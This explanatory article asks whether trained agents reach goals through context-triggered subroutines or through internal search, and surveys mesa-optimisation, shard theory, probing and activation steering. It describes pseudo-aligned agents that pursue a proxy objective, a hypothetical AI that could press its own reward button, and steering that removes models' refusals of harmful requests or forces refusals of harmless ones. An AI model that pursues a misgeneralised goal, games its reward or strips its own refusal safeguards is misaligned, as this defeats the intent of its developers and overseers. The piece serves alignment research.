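# Whether trained agents pursue goals through context-triggered subroutines or through search over plans

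## Two ways an agent can reach the same goal

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, for example by steering a character through a maze, moving a chess piece or writing the next word of a reply. Developers seldom write its decision rules by hand. Instead, they train a neural network until it reliably reaches some goal. The network may do this in either of two ways, or by a mix of both. It may run context-triggered subroutines, which are learned computations that each push behaviour in one direction when certain features are present and otherwise stay weak or inactive. Or it may search over plans by considering possible courses of action, predicting their results and taking the one its evaluator ranks highest. The evaluator is the part of the network that scores plans or outcomes.

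The difference matters most in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because two agents that behave identically in every training situation can behave differently in a new one. Shard theory describes a trained agent largely as a collection of context-triggered subroutines, while research on mesa-optimisation concerns trained models that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own.

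A policy is the function, here a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into an action. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a reward, a number that depends on how things went, and training changes the policy so that later rewards are higher on average. Training usually uses gradient descent, in which the training program works out which small change to each of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) would reduce a measure of error or, in this case, raise the expected reward. It makes all the changes at once and repeats the procedure many thousands of times. The weights normally stay fixed after training, but the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes layer by layer on the way to an action, vary from one observation to the next.

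### Cheese on a 7×7 grid

In this example, the agent moves on an open grid of seven columns and seven rows. Squares are labeled (column, row), counting from zero at the bottom left. The agent starts at (0,0) and moves one square right, left, up or down at each step. If it walks into a wall or the edge, it stays where it is. Throughout training, the cheese is at (6,6), and the reward is higher the sooner the agent gets there.

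Agent A has two rules. If there is cheese within three steps, A steps toward it; otherwise it alternates between moving right and moving up. In training, A reaches (5,4) after nine steps. The cheese at (6,6) is then three steps away, so the cheese rule takes over, and A arrives on step 12. Agent B compares sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one that reaches the cheese soonest. The shortest routes take 12 steps, so B also arrives on step 12. There are 924 such routes, and if B breaks ties in favour of the one A takes, the two agents follow identical paths.

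Both agents then receive the same reward if it depends only on the path. Training does not even establish that A has a rule about cheese, since alternating right and up would reach (6,6) in 12 steps without one. The differences between the agents appear once somebody changes the grid.

| Layout | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese at (6,6), as in training | 12 steps | 12 steps |
| Cheese at (0,6) | never arrives; ends at (6,6) | 6 steps |
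| Cheese at (2,4) | 6 steps | 6 steps |
| Cheese at (2,4), walls at (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3) | never arrives; sticks at (2,2) | 6 steps |

With the cheese at (0,6), every square on A's staircase is six or seven steps from the cheese, so the cheese rule never fires. With the cheese at (2,4), A comes within range after three steps, at (2,1), and walks straight up to the cheese. When there are walls, the same rule traps A at (2,2) by repeatedly pushing it up into the wall at (2,3). B goes up the left-hand column and through the gap at (0,3) without losing any time.

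B's method takes more computation than A's. With four possible actions at each step, there are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, sequences of 12 moves. A brute-force search predicts the outcome of every one, whereas A needs only one distance check per step. A search that spreads outward from the start and marks each square when it first reaches it takes far less computation than brute force, because it handles at most 49 squares. Even so, a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it must produce an action.

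### What good behaviour leaves open

Getting past the walls, as B does and A does not, doesn't show that an agent searches. The table rules out A's particular rules, but not rule-following in general. Without the three-step limit, A would step toward the cheese at any distance, sideways first and then up or down, and would match B's step count for every position of the cheese on the open grid. It would still get stuck below the wall. If it also had a rule to walk left along any wall overhead until it could get past, it would reach the cheese there too, in 10 steps instead of 6. Test designers can always add another layout, but a defender of the rules can always add a rule to handle it.

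Failure is also ambiguous evidence. Suppose an agent searches only three moves deep (64 sequences) and scores each sequence by how near the cheese it ends, ignoring walls. This agent mixes the two mechanisms, because it compares plans but scores them with a heuristic, a rule of thumb that involves no comparison. If it starts at (2,2), below the wall, no sequence of three moves ends nearer the cheese than it already is, so the scores don't favour leaving and it can get stuck exactly where A does. If it searches five moves deep (1,024 sequences), it finds a way round. An observer who saw only the three-move version fail might well conclude that it does not search.

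*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows formally that if two hypotheses about a model predict the same actions everywhere in a finite test, no result of that test can separate them, though a record that includes internal activations may. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one that feeds signals back in a loop and one that passes them along a one-way chain, with identical input–output behaviour at the moment the output appears. No number of trials measuring only this behaviour can tell them apart, but recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

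Ordinary training can produce networks that perform similarly but work differently inside, even though nobody designs them to. He and colleagues also examined Pythia-160m, a small language model trained ten times with only the random seed changed. In one task, the model reads that John and Mary went to a shop and that John gave something away, and it has to name Mary as the recipient. All ten runs get between 91 and 99% of such cases right. To find which attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) carried the answer, the researchers replaced the outputs of chosen heads with outputs recorded on a different prompt. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model's answer followed the replacement more than 90% of the time. Two runs needed one head, four needed two, three needed three, and the smallest set the search found in the remaining run had five.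 Within one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100% for most of training, while the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from 93% to 29%.

The ten runs undermine the assumption that networks trained the same way, with similar scores, also work similarly inside. They are not evidence that training produces both rules and search, because these networks differ in how many components carry an answer, not in whether they use rules or search.

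Behavioural tests are still useful. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for testing agents under varied conditions rather than judging them by score alone, treats these tests as a way to find patterns, whose implementation other researchers can then investigate. On the grid, moving the cheese was a simple test that conclusively ruled out A. If an agent kept finding the shortest routes through hundreds of unfamiliar mazes, it would need so many special rules to do so without search that search would be the better guess. Researchers look at the activations for more direct evidence.

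### Reading activations with probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Suppose a neural network implements A, and researchers want to know whether it represents which column the cheese is in. They run the network through a few thousand mazes, record the activations *h* of one layer, label each record with the cheese's column, and fit the classifier to this data. The simplest probe is linear. It computes *Wh* + *b*, where *W* and *b* are the fitted parameters, and picks the column with the highest score. If the probe predicts the column correctly in new mazes, the activations contain that information.

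Because the cheese appears in A's observation, the network may carry its position through several layers without using it to choose actions. With the cheese at (0,6), a probe could identify the cheese's column correctly at every step while A moves to (6,6), making the same moves it would make on a grid with no cheese.

Probes for plans run into the same difficulty, with a greater risk of a false conclusion. To detect B's search, a researcher might train a probe to predict the agent's next four moves. Far from the cheese, that probe would also succeed on A. From any square on the diagonal, A goes right, up, right, up, so its next moves can be predicted from its position even though the network contains no plan. A sensible control is to train a second probe on the raw observation and compare its accuracy with the first. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used this control in *Interpreting Emergent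 Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, on an agent that pushes boxes, to judge how much their probes were reading from the agent's representations and how much the probes had learned to compute themselves. For A, the two probes would score about equally, so the first probe's success would not be evidence of a plan.

A probe can also detect something that only correlates with its target. *Searching for Search*, a post written at the AI company Conjecture, gives the example of probes that predicted "king safety" from the activations of the chess program AlphaZero. The number of pieces on the board correlates strongly with king safety, so a probe that detected only the piece count might look just as successful.

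A flexible probe might also learn to predict the labels even if the network doesn't represent them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying network internals, describes a check for this. Researchers give the inputs random labels, train the same kind of probe on those, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the difference is small, the original probe's success may owe more to its own flexibility than to anything the network represents.

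An experiment similar to the cheese grid gives one reason for caution when a probe fails. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grids from 7×7 to 15×15 and trained probes to recover what each square contained: wall, open floor, goal or the agent itself. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe correctly identified 39.1% of squares, while a probe with a nonlinear hidden layer identified 75.7% from the same activations. Anyone who used only the linear probe would have badly underestimated how much of the map the activations hold, although the worry about flexible probes applies to the higher figure.

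Search is harder to probe for than a map because nobody knows in advance what form the candidate plans take. In the walled grid with the cheese at (2,4), an agent must cross row 3 at one of four open squares to get above the wall, and the shortest routes through them take 6, 10, 12 and 14 steps. A network could compare those four crossings, choose (0,3), and work out individual moves only as it went along. This would be full search over plans, but a probe trained to detect candidate sequences of moves would find none. *Searching for Search* makes the general point that researchers who set out to test whether a network proposes candidates in practice test whether it proposes them in a format their method can detect. A negative result is therefore evidence that the network doesn't propose candidates in that format, but little evidence that it doesn't propose them at all.

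*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every attempted probe for some piece of information fails, that is strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the information is absent. This seems right for something as definite as the column of the cheese, provided the attempts covered different layers and different kinds of probe. The argument applies poorly to search, because search is a way of computing and no single piece of information indicates its presence.

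### Changing activations: ablation, patching and steering

To find out whether a network uses what a probe can read, researchers make a causal intervention: they change the activations and see whether behaviour changes as their hypothesis predicts. The bluntest version is ablation, which overwrites some activations with zeros, or with their average over many inputs, and so removes whatever they contributed. A finer variant removes only what a probe has found. If *w* is the direction in activation space along which a linear probe separates two classes, the experimenter replaces *h* with

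*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*,

which deletes the component of *h* along *w* and leaves the rest alone. If the agent then goes wrong, the deleted component mattered.

Ablation can remove several kinds of information at once, which makes it hard to tell which one the model needed. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations reflect the landmark, but also the language of the sentence and the fact that it is about a place. Ablating them may break the answer because any of this information is lost. Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing the activations at one point in the model with the saved ones. Because the two prompts differ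 only in the landmark, a shift in the output from "Rome" toward "Paris" means that the activations at that point carry the landmark, or something computed from it, and that later computation depends on it. Repeating the swap at each layer shows where the information matters.

We can run the same experiment on the cheese agents by saving one layer's activations at the start of a run with the cheese at (0,6), and using them to replace that layer's activations at the start of a run with the cheese at (6,0). If the network implements B and the layer carries the cheese's position, the agent will first move up instead of right. If the network implements A, the agent will still move right, because the cheese is out of range in both mazes and A's first move is the same in each.

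The direction of the swap also matters. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the activations being replaced were necessary. A component can be sufficient without being necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that are each enough on their own. Disrupting one changes nothing, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it plays no role. Real networks contain such backups. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, researchers disabled a component and others made up for about 70% of its effect. An ablation with no visible result is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing.

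Arghal and colleagues probed the language-model navigator at the markers that separate conversation turns and could recover a coarse map from a single layer. Patching those positions one layer at a time did not change the agent's choice of action. Patching had an effect only when they applied it to all layers at once, and then only at the grid text or the position just before the action. They call these experiments preliminary. The map might not be used by any later computation, or the network might store it in several places so that altering one copy makes no difference. The patching results are consistent with both explanations.

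Steering adds a vector to the activations instead of swapping them. The experimenter commonly averages the activations over inputs of one kind, subtracts the average over inputs of a contrasting kind, and adds the resulting vector *v*, multiplied by a chosen strength α, while the network runs, so *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. On the grid, one might subtract "cheese on the right" from "cheese on the left" and see whether the agent turns left. In five chat models tested by He and colleagues, adding a single direction made the models refuse between 94.5 and 99.8% of harmless requests. Removing a single direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from between 65 and 91% to at most 1.4%.

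Barez and colleagues accept steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism. They warn that a steering vector that works on one set of inputs may fail on another, and that it may act on several features at once or produce the behaviour by a route the network does not normally take. In the grid, for example, shifting the represented position of the cheese would redirect B, but it would also redirect an agent that follows the simple rule of stepping toward cheese at any distance, without comparing alternatives. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to find the alternatives that B compares, change the predicted result of one, and check whether B's choice changes accordingly.

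## Search over plans scored by an internal objective

An experimenter looking for the alternatives a network compares needs a definition of search that describes the network's internal computation. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition that later writers have argued over. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it explicitly represents an objective function and internally searches through a space of possibilities for those that score high on that function.

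A search can cover outputs, plans, strategies or entire policies. Agent B searches over sequences of moves on the cheese grid and selects by score, so a change in the scores can change what it returns. Its objective is explicit because an identifiable part of the program counts the steps to the cheese. Agent A's rules refer to cheese, but no part of A ranks one outcome above another. Gradient descent also meets the definition, because it searches over settings of the weights and scores them by training error.

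A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so, because its designer already did the searching. The example comes from Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), and Filan credits Abram Demski with at least half of it. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about image classifiers. Training searches for weights that produce few errors, but the trained network does not, in general, search for anything when it labels a picture.

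In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger explained that the definition concerns mechanism because behaviour in training cannot show whether a model searches or runs on heuristics. Anyone estimating which kind of model training will produce therefore has to know what each looks like inside.

### Base, mesa- and behavioural objectives

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained model that is itself an optimiser, with *mesa* chosen as the opposite of *meta*. The training procedure is the base optimiser, and it chooses between models using the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected total reward. The mesa-objective is the criterion the trained model uses in its own search. Programmers don't write this criterion; training finds one whose pursuit does well in the training situations, and several different criteria may do so.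 "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not to a second agent inside it.

The behavioural objective is what a system appears to optimise, judging by its actions. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour, would recover. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, but it can be uninformative. For example, a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective that assigns 1 to behaving exactly as this bottle cap does and 0 to anything else.

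Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap between base and mesa-objective with a maze. Suppose developers train an agent in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. The base objective is

*O*_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise.

In these mazes it always agrees with

*O*_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

The developers then put the agent in mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to the blue doors, or it may navigate just as skilfully to the red objects. In the second case, its behavioural objective is *O*_alt. If it finds its way by searching for routes that end at something red, *O*_alt is also its mesa-objective, and Hubinger and colleagues call the agent pseudo-aligned, meaning that its objective matched the base objective on past data but does not match it in general. Going to a red object would not by itself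 show that the agent has a mesa-objective, because a rule that turns it toward anything red could produce the same behaviour.

Hubinger suspected that OpenAI Five had a behavioural objective but no coherent mesa-objective. The system, which OpenAI built to play the video game Dota 2, played at a roughly professional level and behaved as if it were trying to win. On AXRP, Hubinger guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics that gradient descent had kept because they led to wins. This was speculation, since nobody had traced the system's internals.

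Filan, the podcast's host, asked Hubinger about a harder case. A bad programmer writes a maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path and a function called "my_maximizer" minimises whatever it receives, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of path length, because it selects for short paths. Somebody who could read the variable names but not the implementation would get the objective backwards. Similarly, a probe that finds path length in a network's activations does not show whether the network selects for long or short paths.

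Hubinger and colleagues qualify the definition themselves. They are ultimately worried about systems that push the world in a coherent but unsafe direction, and they assume that a system which searches has enough structure to do this. In a footnote they call the assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. It may not be necessary, since a guided missile can home in on its target by formula, without comparing courses. It may not be sufficient either, because an agent could search carefully before every move using an evaluator that ranks cheese highest in some rooms and lowest in others, and its behaviour over a whole maze would then serve no consistent end. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a given model is one.

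### Selection and control

The 2019 definition leaves out control processes, such as the heat-seeking missile. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that people use "optimiser" for two different things. A selection process constructs a candidate, finds out how good it is and tries again. It can return to any option, and only its final output counts. A control process gets one run. The missile takes a single path, steering by its sensors, and every turn affects which turns it can make next. Somebody with a device that could teleport them to any point in space and back could find the same target by selection, trying one place after another.

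Demski thinks it is not obviously right to exclude control. A plant achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings, though no part of it seems to represent a target. A guided missile might use a simple model of the world to track its target but compute its steering from explicit formulae (Demski is not sure how real ones work). Such a missile would have no goal in the mesa-optimiser sense, but he thinks systems become "agent-like" before they begin to search.

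Control and selection can also occur in one system. A chess program has to play each game once, and every move matters, so from the outside it is a control process. But it chooses each move by examining and scoring many positions, which is selection. Demski observes that selection describes what happens inside a process, whereas control is mostly about how well a system does in its surroundings. Skilful control is therefore compatible with either mechanism, as with A and B, which both control the agent on the grid although only B selects.

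### Two meanings of "search"

People who agree that search is the mechanism to look for still disagree about what counts as search. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (August 2022) argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce it. He defines search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one, which is what Demski calls selection. The more candidates a process considers, the more search-like it is for Vendrov, and his central example of something that doesn't search is a thermostat, which considers none.

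In *What's General-Purpose Search*, John Wentworth (2022) thought that listing actions and predicting the consequences of each was only the crudest way of searching. He defined general-purpose search as any process that takes in a goal or problem from a fairly broad class and returns a plan that achieves the goal or solves the problem. The plan's consequences determine whether the process succeeded, however it found the plan.

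His example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store. Time is scarce, so they look for a gap in their calendar, then pick whichever store is closest to where they will be before or after. Frozen food has to get home quickly, which may rule out a slot that looked fine at first. They can leave the exact route and the space in the car for later. Nearly all of this thinking is about constraints, each of which rules out many plans at once, so the person doesn't imagine a hundred complete trips and rank them.

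*Searching for Search* describes the same approach in chess. A player may look for threats, because any successful plan has to deal with them, so for a while the player considers threats rather than moves. Constraints also carry over from one goal to another. For example, nearly every plan for a long-distance trip includes booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination.

### A* and relaxed problems

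Wentworth's account has to explain how a search that handles many goals can be efficient. Such a search cannot rely on rules of thumb made for one goal, but without any rules of thumb it would be impractically slow. His answer uses A*, a standard route-finding algorithm.

A* keeps a list of the squares it has reached and gives each square *n* the total

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the number of steps taken to get there and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the distance still to go. It repeatedly takes the square with the lowest total off the list and adds that square's neighbours. When the target itself comes off the list, A* returns the route that led there.

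The estimate comes from a relaxed problem, which is the original problem with some constraints removed. Without the walls, and without the rule that the agent moves only along rows and columns, the shortest route through a maze is a straight line. Its length is easy to compute, and it serves as *h*. On the walled grid from the cheese example, with the start at (0,0), the cheese at (2,4) and walls at (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3), the totals include these:

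| Square | Steps so far, *g* | Straight-line distance to cheese, *h* | Total, *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), the start | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| (0,2) | 2 | 2.83 | 4.83 |
| (2,2), below the wall | 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| (3,2), to its right | 5 | 2.24 | 7.24 |
| (0,4), past the gap | 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| (1,4) | 5 | 1.00 | 6.00 |

At (2,2), where agent A gets stuck, A* only records a poor score. The way up is blocked and the step to the right raises the total to 7.24, so A* turns to (0,4), continues to (1,4) and reaches the cheese in six steps. If it breaks ties in favour of the square nearer the cheese, it processes nine or ten squares before taking the cheese off the list. A search that spreads evenly in every direction may have to process all 19 squares within five steps of the start.

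Removing constraints can't make the shortest route longer, so the straight line is never longer than the real route. This guarantees that A* returns a shortest route. If a shorter one existed, some square on it would still be on the list with a lower total than the cheese, and A* would have taken that square first. Removing fewer constraints gives a better estimate. If we remove the walls but still require moves along rows and columns, the estimate at the start is 6, which is the true distance.

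Wentworth thinks it is important that such estimates depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps plan a drive between almost any two towns, but it doesn't help moderate an online debate. The shopper's first step also relaxes the problem, since they ignore every constraint except time to get a short list of possible slots. A process that can relax problems can make its own rules of thumb for a new goal, so it can be both general and reasonably fast.

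A* is also retargetable, meaning that changing only its goal input makes it pursue a different goal. Given another target square, it recomputes *h* and runs as before. Wentworth connects this to the way search breaks problems into parts. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle may go through Sacramento, and finding the way to Sacramento is itself a route problem, so the same retargetable procedure can plan both the whole journey and its stages.

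Vendrov and Wentworth both count A* as search, but for different reasons. Vendrov points to the number of candidates, which can reach millions on realistic problems. Wentworth stresses that A* works out routes to places between Los Angeles and Seattle and uses its estimate of the remaining distance to decide which to explore further, without ever listing and comparing complete routes.

### Cases on which the definitions disagree

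Vendrov and Wentworth disagree about whether human problem-solving is search. Vendrov estimates that a person solving a problem directly evaluates perhaps a few dozen possibilities and relies on abstractions and analogies for the rest, which he calls "not very search-like". Wentworth considers this advanced search. Hubinger said on AXRP that people clearly search and plan at least some of the time, but that much of what they do runs on heuristics. He regards them as real but atypical mesa-optimisers.

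Vendrov brought up Gauss–Jordan elimination, a method for solving systems of linear equations, because Wentworth's description of search seemed to include it and he thought it strange to call it search. Given *x* + *y* = 7 and *x* − *y* = 1, the method subtracts one equation from the other to get 2*y* = 6, so *y* = 3 and *x* = 4. It produces the answer without generating any wrong ones first.

| System | Hubinger and colleagues | Vendrov | Wentworth |
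|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | no: it has no options to search | no | no: it handles only temperatures and returns no plan |
| Lookup table | no | no: it retrieves one stored answer | no, if the class of problems must be broad |
| Gauss–Jordan elimination | no: it scores no candidates | no | depends on whether linear systems are a broad enough class |
| A* | yes | yes | yes |
| Person planning a shopping trip | yes, if calendar slots count as a search space | only slightly | yes |

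A commenter on Vendrov's post objected that Wentworth's definition of search is far too broad, since it seemed to cover lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth replied that the definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, because search is about general problem-solving. He added that AI researchers have historically used the word this way and that the arguments about mesa-optimisation depend on this meaning.

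The reply is stronger against lookup tables than it first appears. A table could easily store a shortest route for each of the 2,401 pairs of start and cheese positions on the open 7×7 grid. But if walls are allowed, each of the other 47 squares can be open or walled, which gives about 141 trillion layouts even with the start and cheese fixed. No realistic network could store an answer for each, so one that reliably solved unfamiliar layouts would have to contain something more general than a table.

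But that "something" need not compare alternatives. A person who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually find the exit of any maze whose walls all connect to its outer edge, without comparing routes. Wentworth's definition concerns the range of problems a process can handle, while Vendrov's concerns the steps it takes. The 2019 definition reads more like Vendrov's because it includes a space of possibilities and scores, although Vendrov believed that Hubinger had something closer to Wentworth's in mind.

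### Four properties to check in a network

Researchers studying a real network can avoid arguing over the word "search" by checking separately whether the network represents alternatives, evaluates them, has a distinct objective, and can be retargeted.

A network represents alternatives if its activations carry information about courses of action that the agent does not take. The alternatives may be partial, like the shopper's calendar slots, or may not exist as separate items. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) gives the example of binary search, which starts with all the options and discards half of those left at each step. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) offers more direct evidence. It reports that a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban has activations for two competing paths and a winner-takes-all mechanism that settles on one.

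To evaluate plans, a network must choose between routes based on where it predicts they lead. A network that represents two routes but always takes the left-hand one doesn't meet this requirement. If a wall appeared at (0,3) on the grid, A* would switch to the ten-step route through (4,3). The causal intervention already described for B, applied to the predicted result of a single route, would test for the same switch in a network.

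A distinct objective is an identifiable part of a system that encodes what counts as success. It can exist without any search, as in an ordinary thermostat, which stores its target temperature. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions whether researchers will always find a complete goal inside an agent. Its example is a mouse that learns to search a grid for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. The paper concludes that the surroundings partly define the goal. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, the mouse's mesa-objective would be yellow things, though its behaviour would fit "cheese" equally well as long as nothing else in the grid was yellow. A researcher who found the yellow-detector would know what the search uses, but would also need to know the grid to predict what the mouse ends up with.

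Some alignment proposals would replace a trained model's goal and keep its search, which requires the search to be retargetable. *Searching for Search* argues that a general-purpose search must take its target as an input, and suggests looking for a search module and a separate mechanism that supplies the target. But an agent can be retargetable without searching. For example, an agent that always steps toward the cheese, however far away it is, will reach it anywhere on an open grid. Nor does search guarantee that an agent is fully retargetable. An agent might compare only sequences of moves to the right and up, because the cheese in training was always at the top right. If it starts at (3,3) and its evaluator is given the target (0,0), it will compare its options correctly, but none of them will lead there. A fair test therefore changes only the goal input, uses targets that never occurred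 in training, and records how many of them the agent can reach.

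## Subroutines triggered by context and the shard theory of values

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner asked what each reward changes inside a learner and what a long series of such changes adds up to. Hubinger and colleagues had instead defined a kind of search and asked whether training would produce it. Pope and Turner published their answer, "The shard theory of human values", in September 2022, when Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. They focused on people because humans are the only known general intelligences that acquire human values, but they expected the same account to help with AI systems trained by reinforcement learning.

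CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile, which activates the brain's reward circuitry. Credit assignment, the process that traces a reward back to the thoughts and decisions responsible for it, then strengthens thoughts such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. These thoughts come more readily in similar situations afterwards, and their lasting influence on the person's decisions is a "friendship shard".

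### Assumptions and definitions

Pope and Turner make three assumptions about the brain. First, most of its circuits start out close to random and acquire their function through learning, so the genome does not specify them in detail. Second, the brain does self-supervised learning. It keeps predicting what it will sense next and corrects itself when the prediction fails, which builds a world model, an internal representation of what exists and what leads to what. Third, the brain does reinforcement learning. The genome specifies some simple reward circuitry that responds to things like sugar, and a reward makes the mental steps that led to it more likely in similar contexts.

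In shard theory, a value is a contextual influence on decisions. If a pupil values doing well at school, then in a range of situations something in the pupil favours actions and plans that lead to learning and good marks, though it may have no effect on a beach holiday. A shard is the set of context-triggered computations left by similar past reinforcement events, and a subshard is one of those computations. For example, a baby's juice-shard contains all the computations that drinking juice has strengthened, including the subshard "if there is a juice pouch in front of me, grab it".

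### From grabbing a pouch to planning for one

The baby first gets juice more or less by accident. The sugar activates the reward circuitry, and credit assignment strengthens whatever was guiding the baby's arm at the time. After some repetitions, the baby reflexively grabs juice when it sees it, but this reflex doesn't help when the pouch is behind the baby's back.

Meanwhile, the world model has been improving for reasons unrelated to juice, and it now represents the pouch as an object that is still there when the baby looks away. A remembered pouch can therefore trigger turning around or crawling across the room. These movements lead to juice, so reward strengthens them too. The trigger is now a concept in the world model rather than something in the visual field. Pope and Turner expect most shards to attach to such concepts, and few to raw sensations or to reward itself.

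Once the child can imagine a sequence of actions and predict where it leads, the juice-shard can influence which sequence the child chooses. It might bring up a memory of drinking juice at the right moment, if doing so has led to juice before. Pope and Turner describe this influence as a bid for plans that include juice, rather than an evaluator's score.

Shard theory is therefore compatible with planning in trained agents. Shards range from reflexes to influences that use a planner, but Pope and Turner do not think of them as full subagents, each with its own goal, world model and planner. The juice-shard shares its world model with every other shard, and many shards are inactive for most of the day. *Shard Theory*, an overview page that collects posts on the subject, goes somewhat further and allows that a large network could contain shards sophisticated enough to resemble negotiating parties,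 which might explain why people act against their better judgement.

A shard that works through planning can also affect which other shards activate. Somebody with a strong concern for their health may choose a route home that avoids the sweet shop. They then don't see the sweets, so their inclination to buy them is neither triggered nor further strengthened by reward. It is unclear whether this process would eventually leave a single objective in charge. Without such a process, behaviour can look inconsistent. A baby that turns from the juice to an interesting adult and back again is easier to describe as having two influences whose strength varies with what is in view than as maximising any one quantity.

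### What a single reward changes

Pope and Turner's account relies on reward affecting behaviour in "similar" contexts. A policy with two actions is enough to show what "similar" must mean.

Suppose an agent can either approach some cheese or stay put. Each feature *i* of the situation is active (*x*ᵢ = 1) or inactive (*x*ᵢ = 0) and has a weight *w*ᵢ. The agent adds up the weights of the active features, *z* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and approaches with probability

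*P* = σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 when *z* is 0. A policy-gradient method adjusts the weights so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable. Here the adjustment after each action is

Δ*w*ᵢ = η*A*(*a* − *P*)*x*ᵢ,

where η is the learning rate, *a* is 1 if the agent approached and 0 if it stayed, and *A* is the advantage, a measure of how much better things went than expected. The factor (*a* − *P*)*x*ᵢ is the derivative, with respect to *w*ᵢ, of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken.

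All the weights start at 0, with η = 1 and *A* = 1. The agent approaches nearby cheese and earns a reward. Each active weight grows by 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the inactive weights stay at 0.

If the only active feature is "cheese is near", the agent's chance of approaching nearby cheese rises to σ(0.5), or 0.62. Its chance of approaching distant cheese stays at 0.50, because no feature with a changed weight is active there. If the agent also has a second feature, "cheese exists", which is active whenever there is cheese anywhere, the same reward raises both weights. The chance of approaching nearby cheese then rises to σ(1), or 0.73, and the chance of approaching distant cheese rises to 0.62, although the agent has never been rewarded for approaching distant cheese.

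| Rewarded approaches to near cheese | Near, no shared feature | Far, no shared feature | Near, with "cheese exists" | Far, with "cheese exists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

(The last row keeps the advantage at 1. In practice it would shrink as the agent came to expect the reward.)

How broadly a trigger applies thus depends on which features the rewarded situation shares with others. Later experience can narrow it. If the agent approaches distant cheese after the first reward and the advantage is −1, the shared weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12, and the probability of approaching becomes 0.65 for nearby cheese and 0.53 for distant cheese. Without the shared feature, this agent could learn nothing from distant cheese, because it would have no active weight to change. In a deep network, training also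 produces the features, so two contexts that look alike to an observer may share few of them.

The same equation complicates the idea that reward only strengthens what an agent already does. Suppose all the weights are still 0, the agent stays put beside the cheese, and the advantage is −1. The active weights change by −1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.5, the same as if the agent had approached the cheese and earned a reward. In November 2022, Turner similarly amended his own description to allow that reward can build new tendencies as well as reinforce existing ones.

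### Whether reward becomes the agent's goal

Reward appears in the update rule only inside the multiplier *A* and is not one of the features *x*ᵢ on which the agent acts, so the agent can become very good at earning reward without representing it. Turner made this argument in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward, and he argued that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents.

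His main example is an AI whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern rubbish and bins. Later the AI's world model may become good enough to predict that pressing the button would produce a reward. But predictions about reward have never steered the AI's behaviour, so nothing yet favours a plan to press the button. The rubbish-related computations might even weigh against it, since an AI that reinforced itself for pressing buttons would stop clearing up rubbish.

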